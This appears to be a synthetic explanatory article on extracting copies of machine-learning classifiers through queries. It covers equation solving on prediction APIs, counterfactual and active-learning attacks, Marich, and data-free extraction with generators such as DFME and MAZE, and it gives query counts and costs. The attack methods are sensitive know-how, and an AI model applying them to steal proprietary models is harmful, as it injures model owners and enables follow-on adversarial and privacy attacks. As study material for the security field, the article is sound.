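# Extracting a classifier's decision boundary through queries and generative models

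## Classifiers, decision boundaries and query access

Model extraction means building a copy of a machine-learning model from the answers it returns. Usually, a company trains a classifier, a program that sorts inputs such as photographs or emails into a fixed set of classes, and sells access to it online while keeping the program on its own servers. Customers send inputs and receive labels. Someone who collects enough inputs with their labels can train a second classifier on them, and it may behave much like the first. Researchers call the original the target model, victim or teacher, and the imitation a copy, clone, substitute or student.

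Queries can be artificial inputs rather than real photographs or emails. Since about 2020, several research groups have produced them with generative models, here meaning neural networks that turn random noise into such inputs. Unlike most earlier methods, this approach requires no data resembling the target model's training data.

### From scores to a boundary

To a computer, a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels. A neural-network classifier is a function from that list to a much shorter one, with one raw score per class. The raw scores are the logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so classifiers usually finish with a softmax, a formula that converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into probabilities:

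$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The exponentials make every term positive and the division makes the terms add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so logits of 102, 101 and 100 give the same three probabilities.

A service gives a soft label if it returns the whole list of probabilities, and a hard label if it returns only the most probable class.

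The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the hard label changes from one class to another. The simplest case has two classes, A and B, and inputs with two features, so that every input is a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the plane. Let the logit for A be $x_1 + x_2$ and the logit for B always be 3. The softmax then gives A the probability

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x_1 + x_2 - 3)}}$$

which equals one half exactly where $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. That straight line is the decision boundary. At the point (2, 2), a little above the line, A gets 0.73; at (4, 4) it gets 0.993.

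Multiplying both logits by ten leaves the line and every hard label unchanged, but raises the probability of A at (2, 2) from 0.73 to 0.99995. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) relied on the fact that scaling a linear classifier's weights and threshold by a positive number does not move its boundary. So hard labels can be used to locate the boundary, but only soft labels also show how steeply the probabilities change on either side of it.

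A neural network's decision boundary bends, and for small colour photographs it is a surface in a space of 3,072 dimensions. With ten classes, up to 45 pairs of classes may share part of it. Soft labels give some indication of where the boundary runs. According to *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019), an image to which a network assigns several high probabilities may lie close to a boundary between those classes. It is less safe to infer that an image with only one high probability lies far from a boundary, because trained networks tend to put nearly all the probability on one class. In the example with the logits multiplied by ten, even an input quite near the line gets a probability close to 1.

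### Query access

A query is one input sent to the target model, together with the model's answer. Access is black-box if a user can only send queries, and white-box if the user can also read the model's parameters. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the common commercial arrangement, in which customers pay per query and the interface hides the model's architecture and parameters.

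Queries cost money and providers can limit them, so an attacker has a query budget, the number of inputs the attacker may send. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) lists prices from the early years of prediction services. Google set a minimum of $0.50 per 1,000 queries, and 1,000 queries to BigML, a smaller provider, cost between $0.10 and $5. At Google's minimum price, a million queries would have cost $500.

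Services differ in how much they return. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish five levels:

- the top label alone
- the top label with its probability
- the $k$ most probable classes with their probabilities
- the probabilities of all classes
- the logits themselves

Services also differ in what inputs they accept. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish direct queries, in which the user supplies the exact numbers that enter the model, from indirect queries, in which the service first converts an email or document into features using a procedure the user may not know. An attacker with direct access can submit any point in the input space, including points that don't correspond to any real object.

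### Distillation and generators

Training one model on another's answers began as an engineering technique. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named it distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* and used it to compress a large, slow model into a small one. The engineer runs the large model on a collection of inputs, called the transfer set, and records its soft labels. The engineer then trains the small model on the same inputs to reduce the cross-entropy $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, where $p_i$ is the large model's probability for class $i$ and $q_i$ is the small model's. For given $p_i$, the cross-entropy is smallest when $q_i = p_i$ for every class.

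Soft labels help because the probabilities of the wrong classes also carry information. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, the probability of "garbage truck" for a picture of a BMW is tiny but far larger than that of "carrot". Such probabilities have almost no effect on the cross-entropy, so the method divides every logit by a number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at $T = 1$, and 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 5$.

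Hinton and colleagues trained two networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained alone without regularization, made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels. They then removed every 3 from the transfer set, the images used to train the small network. It still recognised about 87% of the 3s in the test set, and 98.6% after they raised one parameter, the bias for the class "3". They chose the size of this correction using the test images, so the 98.6% is somewhat optimistic. Even so, the small network must have learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits.

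Extraction by training is distillation without the owner's cooperation. The attacker cannot set the temperature inside the target model but can imitate its effect by raising the returned probabilities to the power $1/T$ and rescaling them to add up to 1, as Jagielski and colleagues define the procedure. The lack of a transfer set is a harder problem, but generative models can supply a substitute.

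*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the relevant kind of generative model, the generative adversarial network, which trains two neural networks with opposed goals. The generator $G$ turns a vector $z$ of random noise into a sample, such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from a set of real images and not from the generator. Training adjusts $D$ to increase, and $G$ to decrease, the quantity $\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$, where $x$ is a real image. For every pixel of a generated image, a gradient gives the direction and strength of the change that would make $D$ rate the image as more real, and the chain rule carries this back to the weights of $G$. The generator learns from the real images only through these gradients (Shirvani, 2026, *Image Generation Models*).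 The two networks have to improve together, because if $G$ trains for too long against an unchanged $D$, it may map many different noise vectors to the same image. Diffusion models have since produced better images, but a generator of queries only has to respond to a training signal, not produce good images. In extraction, that signal can come from something other than a judgement of realism.

### What counts as a copy

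Jagielski and colleagues distinguish three goals of extraction. In *task accuracy* extraction, the copy should give the true label at least as often as the target model does. In *fidelity* extraction, it should give the target model's label, even where that label is wrong. In *functionally equivalent* extraction, its output should equal the target model's on every possible input. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) describes task accuracy as measured against the true labels and fidelity as measured against the target model's labels.

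Equal accuracy does not imply fidelity. Take the target model from the plane, which assigns A wherever $x_1 + x_2 > 3$, and a copy with the cruder rule that $x_1 > 1.5$ means A. Five inputs serve as the test:

| Input | True class | Target model | Copy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (3, 3) | A | A | A |
| (0, 0) | B | B | B |
| (1, 1) | B | B | B |
| (0.5, 3) | A | A | B |
| (2, 0.5) | A | B | A |

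Both models label four of the five inputs correctly, but they agree on only three. A copy with no errors would be more accurate but would still disagree with the target model on the last input, which the target gets wrong. So when the target model is imperfect, the goals of accuracy and agreement with the target conflict.

If the target model is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the copy on a share $b$, both above one half, the share on which they agree can be anywhere from $a + b - 1$ to $1 - |a - b|$. Two classifiers that are each 80% accurate may therefore agree on as little as 60% of inputs, and two that are each 95% accurate agree on at least 90%.

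Fidelity is always measured on a particular set of inputs. A copy with the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 3.2$ matches the target model on all five points in the table but differs from it in the narrow strip between the two boundaries, where the table has no points. Functional equivalence rules out such strips. If the service returns soft labels, it also rules out the classifier with logits ten times as large, even though that classifier has the same boundary as the target.

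Even functionally equivalent networks can have different parameters. In the common ReLU design, each hidden unit outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. Doubling a unit's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so no number of queries can distinguish the two versions. Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when the weights of both are known. In practice, researchers mostly judge a copy by comparing its labels with the original's on a sample of inputs.

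### Why attackers want a copy

The literature describes two motives for extracting a model, and they call for different kinds of copies. The first is to have the model without paying for it. Jagielski and colleagues report that by 2019 a single training run of a Google model with 340 million parameters cost about $61,000, and that the search for a good design often costs more than the final training, even before the cost of collecting data. According to Tramèr and colleagues, a provider may try to recover its training costs by charging for queries, but this fails if a customer can extract the model for less than they would have spent on queries. An attacker with this motive wants an accurate copy and doesn't need it to reproduce the target model's mistakes.

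The second motive is preparation for another attack. A copy gives the attacker white-box access to a model that behaves like the target, which they can test without limit and unobserved. They can search the copy for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier err, and then try them on the target. They can also use the copy for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) still lists adversarial examples and the recovery of training data among the attacks that extraction makes possible. Fidelity matters more than accuracy for this purpose, because an adversarial example that works on the copy is more likely to work on the target if the two models make the same errors.

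An attacker does not always need a copy of a classifier to evade it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Rubinstein and Huang, 2010) shows that if one of a classifier's two classes forms a convex region, one with no dents or holes, an attacker can evade the classifier with close to the smallest possible change to the input, without reconstructing the boundary. Neural networks do not generally satisfy that condition, so the result weakens the case for copying a simple spam filter more than the case for copying an image classifier.

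### Origins

Research on the subject began with spam filters. Lowd and Meek considered a sender who can learn from a linear filter only whether it would block a given message, and who starts with one blocked message and one that gets through. The sender changes the features of the first into those of the second, one at a time, until the label flips. The sender then finds the flipping point by repeated halving and measures the other features against the one that flipped the label. For features with continuous values, this recovers the relative weights to any desired precision in a polynomial number of queries, though Lowd and Meek wanted only a message that would pass with the least compromise by the sender. In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues copied models that they had trained in their own accounts on two commercial services, Amazon and BigML. They used the probabilities that the services returned,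 in the simplest cases by solving equations for the parameters. The copies took between 650 and 4,013 queries and matched the targets on every input tested. Later attacks on larger neural networks relied on real data, either a few of the target model's own training examples or a substitute collection of similar images. Random noise had worked as a source of queries for handwritten digits, but Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi (2020), in *MAZE*, also tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. There it produced copies with about a tenth of the target model's accuracy, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Jagielski and colleagues had predicted in 2019 that progress in generative modelling would remove the need for natural data. *MAZE* and, some months later, *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2020) confirmed this for image classifiers, each using a generator that learns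 to produce inputs on which the target model and the copy disagree.

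## How much one answer reveals

An answer from the target model is informative to the extent that the attacker could not have predicted it. Suppose that, before sending an input, the attacker expects class $i$ with probability $p_i$. The entropy of the answer measures this uncertainty in bits:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

If two classes are possible and both seem equally likely, the answer's entropy is 1 bit. If the attacker expects one of them with 99% probability, the entropy drops to 0.08 bits. If the copy predicts the answer with certainty, the entropy is zero and the query reveals nothing.

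The $p_i$ are the probabilities the attacker assigns to the possible answers, not the target model's soft label. If the target model gives an image probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, an attacker who could already predict that output learns nothing from it. When the target model always gives the same answer to the same input, the attacker is uncertain about the answer only because they are uncertain about the model, so the entropy is also the average amount they learn about the model from the query.

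A hard label from a model with $K$ classes carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, the entropy when all classes seem equally likely. For ten classes, that is about 3.32 bits, so ten million labels carry at most about 33 million bits. A network with ten million parameters, at 32 bits each, takes up 320 million bits, so those labels cannot single out one setting of its parameters from all the possible ones.

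Ten million labels may still be enough for a good copy, because many settings of the parameters produce the same labels, and a tiny change to a weight rarely flips one. An attacker who knows how people usually train such networks can also rule out most settings in advance. Even a hundred million labels wouldn't guarantee success, because a label provides the maximum of 3.32 bits only when all ten classes seem equally likely to the attacker beforehand.

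A soft label can carry much more information than a hard label. With two classes, a hard label carries at most one bit, while a probability given to five decimal places can take 100,001 values and so carry up to 16.6 bits. In 2016, according to Tramèr and colleagues, BigML reported probabilities to five decimal places and Amazon to 16 significant digits.

### A threshold on a line

Suppose a classifier takes a single number between 0 and 1 and answers A above some threshold and B below it. An attacker who receives hard labels wants to narrow the threshold to an interval 0.001 wide. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere, the best first query is 0.5, because the two answers are then equally likely and the attacker gains a full bit. If the answer is A, the threshold lies below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25. Each query halves the interval, so after ten it is 1/1,024 wide.

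An attacker who chose queries at random would need about 2,000 to narrow the threshold to an interval 0.001 wide. The threshold lies between two neighbouring queries, and with $n$ random queries that gap is about $2/n$ wide on average. Most of the queries are wasted, because once the attacker has narrowed the threshold to an interval 0.01 wide, 99 random points in 100 fall outside it, where the answer is already certain. An evenly spaced grid, fixed in advance, would still take 999 queries, so most of the saving over random queries comes from using earlier answers to choose each query.

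With soft labels, two queries can be enough. Suppose the attacker knows that the target model is logistic, so that the probability of A is $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(wx + b)})$ with unknown $w$ and $b$. This rearranges to

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = wx + b$$

where the left-hand side is the logit. If the service returns 0.119 at $x = 0.2$ and 0.731 at $x = 0.8$, the logits are −2 and 1. The slope $w$ is therefore 3/0.6 = 5, the intercept $b$ is 1 − 5 × 0.8 = −3, and the boundary, where $wx + b = 0$, lies at $x = 0.6$. Rounding the probabilities to three decimals moves the calculated boundary by less than 0.0002.

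The calculation, which also gives the slope, depends on the curve being logistic. Some logistic curve will pass through almost any two answers, but the calculated boundary may be wrong if the real curve has a different shape.

### Solving for the parameters

A logistic model with $d$ features has $d$ weights and an intercept, or $d + 1$ unknowns. Each returned probability gives one linear equation in these unknowns. Tramèr and colleagues solved such systems with $d + 1$ queries. Random inputs work because random equations are almost never redundant, and the attacker can send them all in one batch. The two-class models in their experiments took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The size of the training set doesn't affect the number of queries needed.

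With $c$ classes there are $c(d+1)$ unknowns and the equations are no longer linear, so Tramèr and colleagues adjusted the copy's parameters until its probabilities matched the returned ones. They used this method to copy a digit classifier on Amazon's service. The classifier had 64 features and ten classes, hence 650 unknowns, and the attack took 650 queries, which cost 7 cents.

BigML's service used decision trees, which run an input through a series of tests on single features until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Every input that reaches the same leaf gets the same probability, so an attacker can't solve a smooth equation to recover the tree but can use the probability to identify the leaf. The attack changes one feature at a time and uses binary search to find where the input moves to a different leaf. Extracting a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,150 queries.

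Tramèr and colleagues also tried equation solving on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units and 2,225 unknown parameters. With 1,112 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 98.2% of test inputs, and with 11,125 queries, on 99.96%. Agreement is likely but not guaranteed here, because the fitting procedure can stop at parameters that differ from the target's but that no small adjustment would improve.

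Extraction takes more queries when the classifier returns only hard labels, without probabilities. For two-class linear models, Lowd and Meek's search for boundary points needed about 2,050 queries on average, about 50 times as many as equation solving. For linear models with more classes, Tramèr and colleagues needed about 26,000 hard-label queries on average to reach 99.9% agreement, roughly 100 times as many as with probabilities.

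### Counterfactual answers

Some services explain a decision with a counterfactual, the nearest input that gets a different label. For a rejected loan applicant, a counterfactual shows what change to the application would have led to approval. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, list counterfactuals among the common forms of explanation. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries*, prove that a single counterfactual can reveal the whole boundary of a linear classifier.

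Suppose the classifier with the boundary $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ receives the point (0, 0). If the service uses Euclidean distance, it returns (1.5, 1.5) as the nearest point across the boundary, counting points on the boundary itself. The shortest path to a straight line meets it at a right angle, so the boundary is perpendicular to the direction (1, 1). The only such line through (1.5, 1.5) is $x_1 + x_2 = 3$. One ordinary label then shows which class lies on which side. The same argument works in any number of dimensions $p$, where the counterfactual supplies $p$ numbers to determine the boundary's $p$ unknowns.

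One answer may not determine the boundary if the service instead measures distance by adding up the absolute changes to the features. The points at distance 3 from (0, 0) then form a diamond, and the service may return the corner at (3, 0). Many lines touch a diamond at a corner without cutting into it, so the answer fits both $x_1 + x_2 = 3$ and $x_1 = 3$. Otto and colleagues show that $p + 1$ counterfactuals are enough for distances of this kind. Every counterfactual lies on the boundary, and $p$ independent points determine it. The attacker uses the extra query to learn in which direction the service moves inputs, and can then choose the other queries so that their counterfactuals are independent.

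These theorems assume that the service finds the exact nearest point and that features can take any real value. But a loan application has features that take only whole-number values, and a service may return a point that is only approximately the nearest. Otto and colleagues also consider *robust* counterfactuals, which keep the new label after any small change up to a known size. These make the attack only slightly harder. With Euclidean distance, one robust counterfactual and one ordinary label still determine the boundary.

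### Extraction as active learning

In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner chooses which examples to have labelled, usually because labels are expensive. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, observe that an attacker who receives only hard labels is in the same position. The closest match is query synthesis, a form of active learning in which the learner can query any input it can construct, realistic or not. Suppose a query-synthesis algorithm can learn any classifier of a given type to within an error $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, from $q$ queries. An attacker can then extract any classifier of that type with the same $q$, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ by running the algorithm and sending its queries to the service. The attacker must know the type, for instance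 that the target model is linear.

For linear classifiers in $d$ dimensions, good algorithms of this kind need a number of queries proportional to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the unit vectors perpendicular to the two boundaries. On a data set of digits with 64 features, Chandrasekaran and colleagues reached an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001 with 900 queries, worth 9 cents at Amazon's price. That is close to the minimum, because it takes roughly $2^{840}$ patches of that radius to cover all the directions in 64 dimensions, and an attacker who gets one bit per answer needs about 840 answers to single out the right patch. The experiment stopped when the copy came close enough to the true boundary, which a real attacker couldn't check, but stopping when the copy stopped changing gave comparable results.

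For more general types of classifier, bounds in learning theory depend on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that classifiers of the given type can label in every possible way. For straight lines in the plane, it is 3. Three points at the corners of a triangle can be labelled with two classes in eight ways, and a line can produce each one. Any four points have at least one labelling that no line can produce. For the corners of a square, one such labelling gives A to two opposite corners and B to the other two.

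Let $D$ be the VC dimension, $\nu$ the target model's error rate against the true labels, and $\varepsilon$ the amount by which the copy's error rate may exceed it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues quote two bounds, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. A learner that doesn't choose its examples needs about $D(\nu + \varepsilon)/\varepsilon^2$ of them, and an active learner needs about $\theta D \nu^2/\varepsilon^2$ queries. The disagreement coefficient $\theta$ is large if good candidates for the copy still disagree over a wide range of inputs. With $\nu = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bounds are $1{,}100D$ and $100\theta D$, so active learning saves about 90% of the queries if $\theta$ is close to 1. The active bound isn't useful for a target model without errors, because it falls to zero queries. Both bounds concern the copy's accuracy on the true labels, not its fidelity to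 the target model.

For some target models, choosing the queries hardly helps. Suppose a classifier on the line from 0 to 1 answers A inside one interval 0.001 wide and B everywhere else, and the attacker has no idea where that interval is. Almost every answer will be B, and an answer carries about 0.011 bits on average. The attacker can't start halving the remaining possibilities until a query lands inside the interval, which can take about a thousand attempts. Chandrasekaran and colleagues acknowledge that, depending on the target, the number of queries active learning needs can grow as slowly as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ or as fast as $1/\varepsilon$, which is no better than learning from random examples.

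### When some answers are wrong

A service could return some wrong labels on purpose. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that this alone does not stop extraction, because the attacker can send each query many times and take the majority answer. If no input gets a wrong answer with a probability above $\rho$, and $\rho$ is less than one half, then an attack that takes $q$ queries without noise takes at most

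$$\frac{8}{(1 - 2\rho)^2}\, q \ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries with it, and succeeds with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$. For a fixed $\rho$, the cost therefore rises only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of $q$. But the fraction in front grows quickly as $\rho$ approaches one half. It is 12.5 at $\rho = 0.1$, 200 at $\rho = 0.4$ and 20,000 at $\rho = 0.49$.

The proof requires that each repetition of a query bring fresh noise and that the service be right more than half the time on every input the attack uses. If the service stores a wrong answer and returns it every time, the attacker learns nothing from repeating the query. A service that draws a slightly different linear classifier for each query violates the second condition close to the boundary, where its answers are wrong about half the time. The query-synthesis algorithms failed against this service. A simpler method that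 averages over random inputs still worked, but it needed more queries.

In practice, independent noise adds far fewer queries than the formula allows. With 40% of labels flipped, Chandrasekaran and colleagues extracted the 64-feature digit classifier to the same precision with 36,546 queries, or $3.65. For $q = 900$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula gives about two million. They used an algorithm designed for noisy labels, not the one that took 900 queries without noise, so the difference between the two counts doesn't isolate the effect of noise. A yes-or-no answer with a 40% chance of being flipped carries at most 0.029 bits, so the 840 bits needed to specify the boundary would take at least about 29,000 queries.

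### Choosing queries for a deep network

Nearly all of these results apply only to simple models. The counterfactual theorems cover only linear classifiers, and the largest neural network in Tramèr and colleagues' equation-solving experiments had one hidden layer of 20 units. Proofs for active learning typically track the set of classifiers that still fit all the answers and show that each query shrinks it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider this analysis very complicated for deep networks and leave it to future work. Methods for exact recovery of deep networks rely instead on the detailed shape of the boundary.

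Choosing queries where the copy is least certain also works beyond linear models, but unevenly. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested it on kernel support vector machines, which can have curved boundaries. They generated random inputs, used the current copy to find the one closest to its own boundary, and sent only that one to the target model. On a data set of census records this took 48 queries, compared with 10,901 for an earlier method, and the copy was slightly more accurate. On the three other data sets it also saved most of the queries, but the copies were 3 to 4 percentage points less accurate. When Tramèr and colleagues tried a similar approach on small neural networks with hard labels, it was hardly better than random queries. They needed an average of 108,200 queries per network for about 99% agreement on test inputs. Finding useful points near the boundary of a deep network takes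 other techniques.

*Marich* (Karmakar and Basu, 2023) describes an attacker who has a pool of public data, such as photographs or news articles, and receives only hard labels from the target model. The attacker chooses queries to maximise the mutual information between the target's behaviour and the copy's, which is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Calculating this requires knowing the target model, so Marich uses a lower bound: the entropy of the copy's predictions minus the average mismatch between the copy's predictions and the target's labels.

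Each round of Marich selects queries in three steps. It first picks the inputs for which the copy's predicted probabilities have the highest entropy. It then groups these by how a slight change to the input would affect the entropy, and keeps some from every group so that the queries vary. Finally, it keeps those most similar to the earlier queries on which the copy and the target model differed most. The attacker sends these inputs to the target model and trains the copy on the answers. The third step is a heuristic, since the bound itself is better when the mismatch is small. Marich looks for mismatches so that training can remove them.

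The method uses the copy's entropy in place of the attacker's real uncertainty, and the two can differ. If the copy is confident but wrong about an input, the classifier's answer would be very informative, but the entropy step would skip that input.

Karmakar and Basu used Marich to attack a deep network that was 91.8% accurate on CIFAR-10, querying it with 8,429 images from ImageNet, a large public photograph collection. The copy was 56.1% accurate, against 41% or 42% for the best of the other selection methods they tested. The 8,429 hard labels carry at most 28,000 bits, a tiny fraction of the bits needed to store the network's parameters, yet they were enough to train a copy with 61% of the target's accuracy. In another experiment, they attacked a linear classifier of handwritten digits that was 90.8% accurate, using 1,863 images of handwritten letters as queries. Marich produced a copy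 that was 74.0% accurate, against 52.6% for the best alternative. If the service had returned exact probabilities, 785 suitably chosen inputs, one more than the number of pixels, would in principle have been enough to reproduce all of that classifier's answers.

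## Training a generator on disagreement

Marich can only choose among inputs the attacker already has. An attacker without such a pool can train a generator to produce queries, but the training needs a signal that separates useful queries from useless ones. Data-free extraction uses the disagreement between the target model and the copy as that signal. The copy learns from an input only when the two models answer differently, because the target's answer then shows how the copy should change. Training therefore adjusts the copy to reduce the disagreement and the generator to increase it.

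The method began as a way to compress networks whose training data was unavailable. *Zero-shot Knowledge Transfer via Adversarial Belief Matching* (Micaelli and Storkey, 2019) and *Data-Free Adversarial Distillation* (Fang, Song and colleagues, 2019) each trained a small network to imitate a large one using only generated images. Both methods relied on white-box access to the large network to calculate exactly how a change to an image would affect its output. *Data-Free Model Extraction* (DFME), by Truong, Maini and colleagues, and MAZE, by Kariyappa and colleagues, adapted the method to a target model that only answers queries.

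### The objective

DFME's objective is

$$\min_{S} \max_{G} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\left[\mathcal{L}(V(G(z)), S(G(z)))\right]$$

$V$ is the target model, $S$ the copy, $G$ the generator and $z$ a vector of random noise. $\mathcal{L}$ measures the disagreement between the outputs of $V$ and $S$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over noise vectors. For a given copy, the inner maximum is the largest average disagreement that any generator could produce. The outer minimization selects the copy that makes this maximum as small as possible. An attacker can't solve either problem exactly, so they alternate small training steps on $G$ and $S$.

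The two-class classifier in the plane illustrates one step of each kind. Its logit for A is $x_1 + x_2$ and its logit for B is 3. Suppose the attacker can see these logits, and the copy's logits are $2x_1$ and 3, so its boundary is the vertical line $x_1 = 1.5$. The disagreement, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' logits, is $|x_2 - x_1|$. If the generator produces the point (1, 2.5), the disagreement is 1.5. It grows if $x_1$ falls or $x_2$ rises, so a training step might move the generator's output to (0.5, 3), where the disagreement is 2.5 and the two models give different labels.

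The copy then takes a gradient step to reduce the disagreement. At (0.5, 3), the copy's logit for A is 1 and the target's is 3.5. The copy's weights on the two features are 2 and 0. A step of size 0.1 adds a tenth of the input to these weights, which changes them to 2.05 and 0.3. The copy's logit rises to 1.925 and the disagreement falls to 1.575. The first weight has moved away from the target's value of 1, because one query isn't enough to determine which weight is wrong. A second query at (2, 0.5), where the copy's logit is too high, changes the weights to 1.85 and 0.25. Both weights are now closer to the target's value of 1 than they were at the start.

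### One round of training

With the settings that Truong and colleagues used, a round of DFME has three steps:

1. The generator turns 256 noise vectors into 256 images. The attacker sends each image to the target model, along with a slightly altered version of it, and gives the same images to the copy.
2. From the answers, the attacker estimates how changes to each image would affect the disagreement. The chain rule carries this estimate back to the generator's weights, and one training step moves them in the direction that increases the disagreement.
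3. The attacker leaves the generator as it is and trains the copy five times. Each time, the generator produces 256 new images, the target model labels them, and a training step brings the copy's answers closer to the target's.

Each round uses 1,792 queries, 512 for the generator's step and 1,280 for the copy's steps. A budget of 20 million queries is enough for about 11,000 rounds.

MAZE divides its queries differently, using 1,408 of the 2,048 in each round for the generator's step. It works with 128 images at a time and sends each one with ten altered versions to get a better estimate. After the copy's five steps, MAZE trains it ten more times on stored answers from earlier rounds, which takes no further queries. This replay keeps the copy from forgetting what it learned earlier. Kariyappa and colleagues found that it improved the copies' accuracy by 7.3% on average.

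All four groups give the copy more training steps than the generator. According to Micaelli and Storkey, the extra steps let the copy match the target on the current images, which pushes the generator towards other parts of the input space in the next round. But Fang and colleagues, who also settled on five steps, warn that too many make the copy heavily biased, because some generated images are useless, especially at the start.

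DFME's printed algorithm contains a sign error. It subtracts the gradient of the disagreement from the generator's weights, just as it does for the copy, which lowers the disagreement when the objective is to raise it. Following the printed step would train the generator to find inputs on which the two models already agree. The sentence introducing the objective also swaps the two roles, but the formula and the rest of the text make the intention clear. Kariyappa and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the generator's loss as the negative of the disagreement, so descending it increases the disagreement.

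### Comparison with an ordinary adversarial network

An ordinary generative adversarial network needs real images to train its discriminator, but data-free extraction has none. Instead, the target model and the copy together serve as the discriminator. Both classify each generated image, and the difference between their outputs replaces the usual estimate of whether the image is real. Of the two, only the copy changes during training, since the attacker can't alter the target model.

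The generator's goal also differs from that of a generator in an ordinary adversarial network, which imitates a fixed set of real images. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the ideal end point of that training as a generator whose images have the same distribution as the real ones, and a discriminator that outputs one half. In extraction, the most useful queries depend on the copy's current mistakes. Once the copy has learned from a group of queries, those queries cause little disagreement, and the generator has to find others. Truong and colleagues describe this as chasing a moving target. Ideally, the copy ends up matching the target on every input, and the generator receives no further signal. The attacker then keeps the copy and no longer needs the generator, which in an ordinary adversarial network is usually the part worth keeping.

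Because the copy keeps changing as it trains, the generator is also less likely to keep turning different noise vectors into the same image. Fang and colleagues argue that the copy quickly learns to match the target on repeated images, so the disagreement on them drops and the generator has to produce something else.

Neither kind of training is guaranteed to reach its ideal end point. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* notes that, for ordinary adversarial networks, the standard conditions for convergence fail once both players are neural networks, and that alternating gradient steps do not solve the game exactly. The same difficulty arises in extraction.

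### Choosing a measure of disagreement

MAZE measures disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} V_i \log \frac{V_i}{S_i}$$

Here $V_i$ and $S_i$ are the probabilities that the target model and the copy give to class $i$. DFME instead uses the $\ell_1$ distance between the target's logits $v_i$ and the copy's logits $s_i$, $\sum_i |v_i - s_i|$. Both measures are zero when the models give identical outputs, but they provide signals of different strength as the copy improves.

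The case of two classes shows why. Let $v$ be the target's logit for A minus its logit for B, $s$ the same difference for the copy, and $p$ the target's probability of A. If each model's logits average zero, the $\ell_1$ distance is $|v - s|$. When the models are close, the gradients of the two measures with respect to the image $x$ are

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx p(1-p)\,(v - s)\,(\nabla_x v - \nabla_x s)$$

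$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\ell_1} = \mathrm{sign}(v - s)\,(\nabla_x v - \nabla_x s)$$

The KL gradient contains the gap $v - s$, so it shrinks as the gap closes. With a gap of 0.1 and $p = 0.5$, the KL gradient is one fortieth of the $\ell_1$ gradient. If the target assigns 99% probability to its answer, the ratio drops to about one thousandth. The $\ell_1$ gradient depends on the gap only through its sign, but it also contains the difference between the two models' slopes. That difference shrinks as the copy improves, so the $\ell_1$ gradient also fades, but more slowly.

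Truong and colleagues give a similar argument for any number of classes, though they acknowledge that it is not a rigorous proof. They also measured the gradients during an attack and found that the KL gradient shrank considerably as the copy's accuracy approached the target's, while the $\ell_1$ gradient fell later and by less. With 20 million queries on CIFAR-10, DFME's copy reached 76.7% accuracy using KL divergence and 88.1% using the $\ell_1$ distance. Truong and colleagues attribute the difference to the shrinking KL gradient. But the switch changed the loss for both the copy and the generator, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better queries. Fang and colleagues had earlier compared four losses on CIFAR-10 and found that the mean absolute error, which is the $\ell_1$ distance divided by the number of classes, worked best.

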